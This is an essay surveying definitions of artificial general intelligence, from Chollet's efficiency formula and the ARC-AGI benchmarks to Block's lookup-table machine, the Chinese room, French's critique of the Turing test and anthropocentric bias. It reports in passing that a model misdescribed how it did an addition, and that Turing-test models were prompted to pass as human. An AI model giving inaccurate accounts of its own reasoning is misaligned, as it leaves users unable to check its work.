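In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or extra practice. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

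He measures priors and experience against the shortest computer program that does a task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a share of the same program. A fact counts toward experience each time it comes up until the system has absorbed it.

The definition also includes generalization difficulty, which is how far the test goes beyond the practice. Chollet measures it as the share of the good program that is missing from the combination of the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the practice perfectly. If nothing is missing, the task needs no generalization.

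For a single task, the definition comes down to

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version is

I = Avg over T of [ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p_C × D / (P + E)]

T is a task within some chosen scope, θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω_T is how much solving it matters. C is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p_C is its probability. D, P and E are generalization difficulty, priors and experience. Courses of practice that fail add nothing to the score, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

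Suppose three systems each win 90% of their games at a new card game, and the shortest good strategy takes 1,000 bits to write down.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0 |

Both learners start with 200 bits of the strategy, and practice offers another 300. The fast learner absorbs these the first time and handles the remaining 500 bits of uncertainty by generalizing well. The slow learner needs to go through the same 300 bits six times. The pre-programmed player scores zero because its programmer worked out the whole strategy. A performance-based definition would rate all three equally on this game.

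Like the Legg–Hutter measure, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it for a real system. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, has "never heard of measuring generalization". Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition.

Chollet's distinction between a learner and what it produces may be more useful than his formula. When a training algorithm produces a network that plays one game, he counts the algorithm as the intelligent system and the finished network as a "skill program", with skill but no intelligence of its own. A language model is the product of training, but it can also work out the rule of a new puzzle from a few examples in its input, which makes it a learner too.

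### Why human innate knowledge is the yardstick

Chollet thinks intelligence is always limited to some range of tasks. People navigate very well in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three, and cannot do it in four. A machine that quickly learned four-dimensional mazes would be more efficient than us at that task, but we would have little reason to care. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds and proposes measuring AI over the range of tasks that matter to humans.

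A fair comparison within that range must account for what each side knows at the start. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that attributes four kinds of innate assumption to humans. In this theory, we expect objects to hold together, to keep existing and to affect each other only by contact. We expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals. We can compare and add small numbers, and we have a basic sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside. Chollet wants a test to assume these and nothing that people learn later, such as words, arrows or the idea of a cat.

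Chollet's formula does not require AI to be human-like in form. It combines all priors into one number, so if two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one that started with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent, however strange its mind. Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar priors because measuring priors exactly is impractical. He says that intelligences very different from ours could exist and have value.

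He makes a separate engineering claim that developers should build Core Knowledge into general AI. The success of language models counts against this claim, since their developers mostly let them learn such assumptions from data.

Language models also raise a problem for Chollet's tests. He says that a system with more extensive priors than a human's shouldn't take a test of this kind, and a model that has read much of the internet has far more acquired knowledge than any infant. How much this matters depends on whether the knowledge is relevant to the test. Knowing the history of Finland doesn't help a model solve a puzzle about coloured squares, and it hardly lowers the model's score under the formula. Having read thousands of similar puzzles would help, but outsiders can't easily tell how much those puzzles contributed to a model's performance.

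### Adapting when knowledge and time run short

Wang defines intelligence without a score, as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He specifies three conditions that make the knowledge and resources insufficient.

A nurse on a busy ward meets all three conditions. She is finite, since she can only remember and do so much at once and has to choose what to attend to. She works in real time, because new patients arrive while she is treating others, and a correct decision may be useless an hour late. She is also open to new tasks and information, since someone may ask her to do something she has never done or tell her something that contradicts what she believed, and she has to respond reasonably.

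Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to decide how to allocate limited resources. An attempt to do this counts as adaptation even if it fails. If the ward changes in a way nobody could have foreseen, the nurse's adjustments may make things worse, but they are still adaptive.

This definition excludes a sorting program, however useful, because it follows a fixed procedure that is always adequate for its one job. It also excludes a program that solves a puzzle by checking every possibility. Evolution doesn't count either, because it changes a species and not an individual that learns from its own past. Wang says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", like instinct in animals, but he grants that instinct is often simpler and works better in a stable environment.

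The definition also includes much that most people wouldn't call AGI, such as a mouse, which adapts with little knowledge and little time. Wang accepts that intelligence comes in degrees, so anyone who wants a threshold for AGI has to add one, presumably by specifying how wide a range of tasks the system must handle. None of this requires a human body or upbringing. Wang insists that a definition must apply to humans without depending on anything specific to them, or it would only define human intelligence.

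Wang mainly disagrees with Legg and Hutter over their refusal to take resources into account. He points out that every intelligence test he knows has a time limit, explicit or not, and that people don't normally consider it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best. But a mind with a computer fast enough to handle everything anyone asked of it would no longer need intelligence in Wang's sense, although nobody would say it had become stupid. Wang could answer that this never happens, because a system open to any task will always meet some that exceed its means. That seems right in practice, but it suggests that limited resources are more a condition intelligence normally works under than part of what intelligence is.

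In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, a journal commentary on Wang's article, the computer scientist Peter Stone (2020) accepts Wang's definition as one among many but thinks it can't stand alone. He argues that it fails Wang's own demand for exactness, because "adapt to its environment" implies nothing definite about beliefs, actions or tasks, and readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient" means. He also worries that narrow definitions can exclude people's work from the field.

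Wang's article partly answers the first point. He argues that no definition of intelligence can be completely formal, since it has to apply to real things, and that even precise mathematics needs interpretation when people use it. That is a fair defence of some vagueness, but it doesn't help two examiners who disagree about whether a particular system adapts, and Wang's definition gives them much less guidance than Chollet's. On the second point, Wang and Chollet are closer than they sound, because Wang offers his as a working definition and accepts that others have theirs.

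### Learning efficiently and learning as people do

Both definitions leave open how a system learns. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that machines should also learn in something like the human way, and listed what that involves.

One example from Lake and colleagues is Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. A neural network practised for about 38 days of playing time and still did far worse than a professional gamer who practised for two hours. The researchers thought the network lacked what people bring to the game. People start with an intuitive physics, so they know that the floes are solid objects that move and carry things. They also have an intuitive psychology, so they can watch somebody else play and see what that person is trying to do.

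People then build causal models, which represent what makes things happen. A player with such a model of Frostbite can immediately pursue a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. A network that has only learned which moves earn points would need more training.

The list also includes building new concepts from parts. Lake had earlier worked on a program that learned handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets as sequences of pen strokes. It could recognize a new character after one example about as well as people, because it already had a model of strokes and how they combine.

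This is good evidence that human-like ingredients can make learning faster, but it doesn't show that they are the only way to do so. A definition can therefore require efficient learning without requiring those ingredients. A machine might learn four-dimensional mazes in a few attempts by using a form of algebra that no human could follow. A system might also have all of the ingredients and still learn slowly, as people sometimes do. Lake and colleagues mostly make an engineering argument, which the results available in 2017 supported. Recent models have weakened it by learning some unfamiliar games faster than people do.

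### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has at most three attempts to construct the second, including choosing its size. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. A typical person can solve most of the test without training.

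AI systems now do very well on such puzzles. A year ago, the best entry in an annual competition scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A tiny model trained from scratch, rather than built on a language model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That beats the previous year's winning score, so training on a wide range of text is not essential for progress on these puzzles, though it probably helps.

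A correct grid is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems, or has only solved that one problem.

In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by acting.

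To set a human standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a little stricter than a median across all players, since it leaves out anyone who gave up. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

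The score therefore measures something close to what Chollet calls experience, because each action gives the system a little more contact with the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly counts a system as an AGI only if it can learn everything that people can learn and is no less efficient at learning it.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in its title. By July the best verified score on the partly secret games was 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one test set-up and 99.9% in another.

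The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations to make room. Faisal's figures show the same gap for later models.

| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's own set-up |
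|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness, or the software around a model, clearly matters, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness alone. In the developer's set-up, which preserves the model's reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, it scored only 62.7% at maximum effort. Much of the difference seems to come from forgetting. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the developer's set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

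Some harnesses add much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write down each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Its designers supplied a method for investigating unknown games, which is a prior in Chollet's sense. By contrast, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when the company only let it keep its reasoning and condense its history, though this was still far below Astra's result.

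Astra also used few actions. In the developer's set-up at maximum effort, it needed fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency of this kind to go on separating humans from AI. (Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the finer figures are best treated as approximate.)

This is a real achievement by Chollet's standard. But that standard counts actions and not the computation used to choose them, so Astra can take any amount of time over a move. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation and energy as possible additions to his definition but leaves them out. Someone who agrees with Wang that scarce resources are essential to intelligence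 would be less impressed by the action counts.

In its notes, Astra recorded objects, their positions and the rules that governed them in a compact algebra of its own. This resembles a causal model built from parts, of the kind on Lake and colleagues' list, and may be why Astra could plan so well. It is much less clear that Astra learned to work this way in anything like the way humans do.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is an AGI. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires *any* skill a human can acquire, and one family of games can't establish that. Developers can also practise on the public games, although the scored ones are hidden. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2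 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) noted that users were complaining of Astra's faults at the time it reached 100%.

### Learning that lasts

Critics often complain that language models need too much data and that they stop learning once their training ends. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 has different implications for each complaint.

Developers train models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Defenders of these models sometimes reply that training has to stand in for evolution as well as childhood. That reply is less convincing on Chollet's account, in which evolution can encode in our genes only a little information about stable features of the world, most of it shared with other animals. A training set supplies much more. Once trained, however, a model can learn a new game from fewer actions than a person needs, so the objection that models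 learn inefficiently applies to their training but not, at least for these games, to the trained model. Whether the amount of training data counts against a model's intelligence depends on how much of that data was relevant to the task.

The complaint about lasting learning concerns what researchers call continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills over its whole life without losing old ones. Chollet's formula mostly leaves this out. It resets the system between tasks for simplicity, although he says it could be extended to lifelong learning. *PotARCin* likewise separates skill acquisition in Chollet's sense, which happens within one task, from continual learning.

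Leaving a neural network's training switched on can damage what it has already learned, because the network stores everything in the same weights and training adjusts them to fit new material. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material with the new reduces the damage but makes every update large and expensive.

Much recent work avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and improving the model's notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns each game only through its input and its own files. It tries a few actions at a time, then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts worth reusing. The files remain when the model's input fills up and is cleared. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on a single graphics card without internet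 access. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's best paper prize with a related idea, which gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

Hendrycks and colleagues would call relying on a file of notes a contortion. Chollet's formalism is less strict, because it allows a system's state to be any string of data that changes with experience, including such a file. If the notes change what the system does next, it seems fair to say that the system has learned something.

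But notes have limits that skills don't. A pianist who has practised a piece for a year doesn't consult instructions while playing, and much of what she has learned would be hard to write down. A model that relies on notes has to find and reread the right ones every time, and it gets no better at anything it failed to record. This may hardly matter over nine hours of games, but it might matter a great deal over years in a job. The best test would be to run a system for months on changing work and see whether it keeps improving. A definition that requires continual learning should specify a period that long, since almost any current model can learn something for an afternoon.

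### A physicist in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of learning. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because most of what general relativity required already existed. Einstein had noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got about half the value that general relativity gives. A system that developed the full theory from this knowledge couldn't have copied it from a textbook. In Chollet's terms, the test limits experience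 and makes the generalization difficulty very high.

This test would be absurd as a requirement for AGI, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed it. It makes more sense to treat it like Turing's imitation game, where passing would be strong evidence of intelligence but failing would show very little.

Even success would need careful checking. A preface added later or a wrongly dated article could put the answer in the training data. The developers also know the answer, and could unintentionally help the system by including the right mathematics or asking about Mercury at the right moment. A system might also fail because it had too little to learn from, since the world had produced much less text by 1911 than developers now use.

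One way around these problems is to look for new discoveries, since a system's training data cannot contain them. AI has already helped make some. The ARC Prize organizers point to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The proof is much better evidence of going beyond the training data than any exam result. But Riemann had already stated the problem in 1859, whereas Einstein had to find new concepts before anyone could say what there was to prove. ARC Prize calls this difference the "invention gap" and plans to test for it in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

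## Whether it must think or behave as humans do

A machine can learn a new game faster than people do and still do it in a way no person would. GPT-6 Astra, which kept its notes in a private algebra, may be an example. Some people take such differences as a sign that the machine only imitates intelligence, and would require an AGI to think, or at least behave, as humans do.

### The argument from non-human intelligence

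Wang gives a clear argument against putting any specifically human trait into the definition. It runs roughly as follows:

1. "Intelligence" began as a word for something humans have, so a definition that didn't fit an ordinary person would be about something else.
2. People also talk meaningfully about the intelligence of animals, groups, aliens and machines, however much they disagree about particular cases.
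3. If such talk is meaningful, human intelligence is one case of something more general.
4. A definition therefore can't make non-human intelligence impossible from the outset.
5. So it can't depend on biological, historical or social properties that only humans have.

At least one founder of AI research meant "alien intelligence" literally, though someone might call it a loose phrase like "smart fridge" and point out that Wang himself ignores the commercial use of "intelligent" to mean "better". John McCarthy wrote in 1988 that the methods for achieving goals with complicated information are similar whether a human, a Martian or a computer program is solving the problem.

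Being able to discuss non-human intelligence doesn't prove that it could exist. Mathematicians can discuss a largest prime number and then prove that there isn't one. Wang's argument also rules out only requirements that are specific to humans. Crows have bodies and parents too, so a definition of intelligence could require a body or an upbringing without breaking his rule, though those requirements would need separate arguments.

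Wang compares choosing a definition to choosing between flying and flying as a bird does. Both are sensible goals for an engineer, but someone who confuses them will reject the aeroplane because it doesn't flap its wings. He accepts that the only way to get intelligence might be to do exactly what the human brain does. In that case, he thinks, "artificial intelligence" would be a badly conceived idea and we should talk about brain emulation instead.

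### Other materials and other processes

Philosophers had already made a similar point about minds in general. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam observed that an octopus can presumably be hungry even though its nervous system is very unlike ours, so hunger can't simply be a particular state of a human brain. Functionalists, including Putnam at the time, define hunger by its causes and effects. A lack of food brings it about, and it makes the animal look for food. Different materials could support the same state, much as different chips can run the same program. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block credits Putnam with a version of functionalism that identifies mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer.

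Multiple realizability makes it hard to insist that a mind needs neurons, but a silicon machine might still have to copy the organization of a human brain, even if it can ignore the chemistry. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes something like this as the dominant view among philosophers. Its supporters would at least doubt that a robot had a mind if its human-like behaviour came from processes very different from ours.

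Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a persuasive example of how a being could be intelligent without thinking as humans do. Humans meet Martians who behave just as we do, and the two peoples trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Their psychologists then find that the two kinds of mind work differently. Perhaps one kind reasons directly in the sentences of its own language, while the other first translates everything into a logical notation, which simplifies the reasoning but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this difference that the Martians weren't intelligent.

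### A machine made of stored answers

Block nevertheless thinks that inner processes matter, and he imagined a machine to prove it. The machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list every conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

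This machine can answer anything as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and typed it in. Block compares it to a man who seems brilliant at chess only because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10^90 possible sequences after thirty turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block's objection to defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says still stands, because a definition should hold for imaginary cases too. But the limit matters for testing, because a real machine that copes with long and varied conversations can't be using a complete table,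 so its success is good evidence of some more interesting process.

Some philosophers reject Block's verdict or his explanation of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Pelczar denies that the machine lacks intelligence. He imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up every response in a vast set of spreadsheets, leaving the body's behaviour unchanged. He thinks the resulting being would believe, want and know what the original person did. He argues that evolution favoured brains for the behaviour they produced, and that their wiring mattered mainly as a means of producing it. If brains evolved to think, he reasons, then thinking must consist in how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. He concedes that an opponent can still say that thinking also involves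 how the brain produces those outputs.

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that such a machine is static. What a person says on Tuesday depends on what happened to them on Monday and what they thought about it overnight, whereas the machine's programmers wrote everything down beforehand. Pelczar answers that the machine's responses also depend on its past, because earlier events determine which spreadsheet is open. He adds that he would still have a mind even if a demon had written down every possible state of his brain before his birth and then moved his brain from one state to the next. This seems to assume what he needs to show, because if the demon moves him from each thought to the next, it isn't obvious that the thinking belongs to Pelczar.

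People can agree with Block without requiring a human-like process. He explicitly excludes only one kind of processing, which is why the Martians still count as intelligent. He thinks the table lacks "richness", which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. Chollet's definition offers one way to specify what is missing, because the table never has to generalize and so scores zero, like the pre-programmed card player.

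### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and send back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

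Critics usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. He answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head, still without understanding Chinese. Philosophers disagree about who is right.

Searle's Chinese room argument does little to show that AGI must be human-like. It assumes that the room's answers are excellent, so it doesn't challenge a definition of AGI based on performance. A definition that requires understanding might exclude the room, but Searle doesn't claim that understanding requires a human brain. He thinks it depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have those powers too, and considers this a question for scientists.

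### A blueprint taken from people

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) call for human-like processes. They define "True Intelligence" by six components drawn from research on human cognition.

An example can illustrate most of these components. Suppose a woman smells smoke while she is reading. She connects the smell with the haze she can see, because her senses feed into one picture of the world ("embodied sensory fusion"). She cares about the smoke because she wants to stay alive ("core directives"). She has a mental framework for kitchen fires, and when the smoke turns out to come from next door's barbecue, she revises it without relearning everything else she knows ("dynamic schemata creation"). Specialized, closely linked parts of her mind handle smells, words and movements (a "multi-expert architecture"). Her mind must also give the smoke priority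 over her reading and make that information available to all the other parts (an "orchestration layer"). The remaining component, "interconnectedness", emerges from the rest, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu say they have no independent way to measure it.

The orchestration layer comes from global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialized processes run unconsciously in parallel, and a few results at a time enter a small shared workspace, which broadcasts them to the other processes. Many current language models also have specialized parts, called experts, and a router that picks some of them for each token. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that this isn't enough, because the model has no limited workspace that the experts' results compete to enter.

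One of the two main reasons given for defining intelligence by its inner organization is that performance standards offer no guidance about what to build. That is true, but a goal doesn't have to include a method. Doctors know what would count as a cure for a disease before anyone knows which drug will work.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu's other reason is that test scores reflect exposure as well as ability. Definitions based partly on how a system learns already address this by using unfamiliar tasks. Subasioglu and Subasioglu themselves cite leading models' low scores on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but newer systems do very well on it.

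Subasioglu and Subasioglu present their definition as a stipulation, allow for intelligence in silicon, and leave open whether even a system with all five measurable components would be truly intelligent. They also distinguish human-like from human-level intelligence and say they are interested in the first. But if Block's Martians turned out to have no orchestration layer, Subasioglu and Subasioglu would have to call the Martians' science and films mimicry, their word for reproducing the outward signs of an ability without the mechanism it is "ordinarily taken to require". It would be more natural to conclude that the mechanism wasn't required. The components could still be good engineering advice, although Subasioglu and Subasioglu haven't built a system to test them.

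### Behaving like a person

A requirement that a machine behave as humans do doesn't depend on any theory of the mind, and the imitation game provides a ready-made test. But French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argues that a thorough version of the game would exclude almost everything except humans. He agrees with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he objects that some intelligent machines would fail.

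French imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but get stuck, since pebbles also move through the air, balloons also stay up, and penguins also have wings. They decide instead to certify that a machine flies if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, and to pass no judgment on machines that fail. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail, so the test only identifies things that fly like a Nordic seagull.

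The imitation game has the same fault, French says, because of what he calls subcognitive questions. These reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The interrogator polls some people from the witnesses' culture beforehand, and then checks which witness answers more like them. French gives several kinds of example:

- People recognize "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The interrogator can time both witnesses on many such pairs.
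- "Flugblogs" would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal. "Flugly" would do nicely for a child's teddy bear, perhaps because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", but not for a glamorous film star.
- Dry leaves make fairly good hiding places, as anyone knows who has jumped into a pile of them, but no definition of leaves mentions it. The interrogator could also ask for ratings of purses as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

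French thinks a machine could get such answers right only if it had experienced the world as we have. Even a being just like us but with eyes on its knees would give itself away, because crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would be different for it. Nobody thinks where the eyes are has anything to do with intelligence. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he calls the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for measuring machine intelligence in general.

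French thinks that any intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations, since analogies depend on it. A starving man, for example, may come to see his shoes as food. But French sees no reason why a machine's network should be the same as ours. Like Block, he accepts some constraint on what happens inside an intelligent system but doesn't think the system has to work the way a human mind does.

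The weak point in French's argument is the claim that a machine can't learn our associations second-hand. People write constantly about leaves, bears and breakfast. In 2001 Peter Turney reported that a simple program could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* replied that the program failed even on simple questions, because it couldn't account for context or how concepts relate. Language models do use context, so this objection is much weaker against them.

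### Machines that seem more human than people

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. As in Turing's game, each interrogator questioned one person and one machine, here on a split screen. These experiments involved 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Jones and Bergen added a longer experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

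Some of the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine | Chosen as the human (5 minutes) | Chosen as the human (15 minutes) |
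|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, in character | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, in character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, not in character | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, not in character | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, not in character | 21% | – |

A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so GPT-4.5's higher score means that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. This can happen because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Not knowing something was another good sign that a witness was human, so the models had to hide how much they knew.

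The effect of the character is the best evidence that the test doesn't measure intelligence. GPT-4.5's score halved without the character, though its knowledge and ability to reason were the same. Benjamin Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". French said much the same 36 years earlier, though he expected machines to fail.

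These experiments don't refute French, because nobody gave the models his kind of test. The interrogators hadn't polled anyone beforehand, and the five-minute games had a median of eight messages, too few for the fifty or more ratings he had in mind. The interrogators couldn't have used his word-recognition test either, because the software delayed the models' messages according to length. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Nobody recruited experts or paid interrogators extra for being right. Jones and Bergen also suggest that conversations of an hour or more might be harder for the models.

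Asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to spot the machine, which French might not have expected. Jones and Bergen think this may be because the training data contain so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though these tactics were rare and those who tried them may just have been good at the game.

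### Two ways to add

A machine can also give the answer a person would by a non-human method, even in simple arithmetic. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another part worked out only the last digit, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

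This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. The part that handles last digits may be a small table of stored answers for the hundred pairs of digits, but schoolchildren memorize those answers too.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from human writing, but had developed its own way of adding while learning to predict text.

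The wrong explanation is a fault, because a user can't rely on it to check the model's reasoning. But the fault is in self-knowledge, which would belong under metacognition in Burnell and colleagues' scheme, and the model could still get full marks for the sum. People also misdescribe how they reach their answers, and we don't usually conclude from this that they can't add.

### Judging an unfamiliar mind

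Dismissing a language model's arithmetic because people add differently would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call mechanistic chauvinism. They think a method should be judged by whether it is general. A method that works for new numbers shows real competence, however odd it is, but a table of memorized sums doesn't, because it can't handle sums it doesn't contain.

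A network can contain both a general method and memorized answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments in which researchers trained networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could develop a general method and still get new problems wrong for a while, because answers it had memorized earlier interfered. Further training then removed the memorized answers, but anyone who tested the network too early would have missed the method it had learned.

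Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability. A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" but still do badly when asked which sentence is better, because the question requires a judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill. Unequal test conditions can also hide an ability. In one study, people beat language models at complicated nested sentences, but the people had received training and feedback and the models hadn't. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

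Such excuses have limits when the subject is general intelligence. In one dispute, models did well at analogies between strings of letters but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Their defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which those models did badly without a tool. That may be a fair defence of the models' grasp of analogy, but not of their generality, because a generally intelligent system should be able to count.

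One could object that humans are the only beings we know for certain to have general intelligence, so perhaps we should distrust anything that works differently. Block made a similar point about sentience in a 2022 post that Pelczar quotes. He noted that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly through electrochemical signals, and said it would be foolish to suppose that this is unimportant.

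The single proven example shows that the human way of being intelligent works, but not which parts of it are needed, just as islanders who knew only seagulls couldn't tell whether flight requires feathers. The example is still a reason for caution, because a test score is better evidence of a person's other abilities than of an unfamiliar machine's.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they would use these as a guide to what to look for and revise the categories as researchers learn how the models work. They also want evidence to be able to settle what a model can do. If reasoning were defined as requiring neurons, every silicon machine would fail the definition, and testing one would be pointless.

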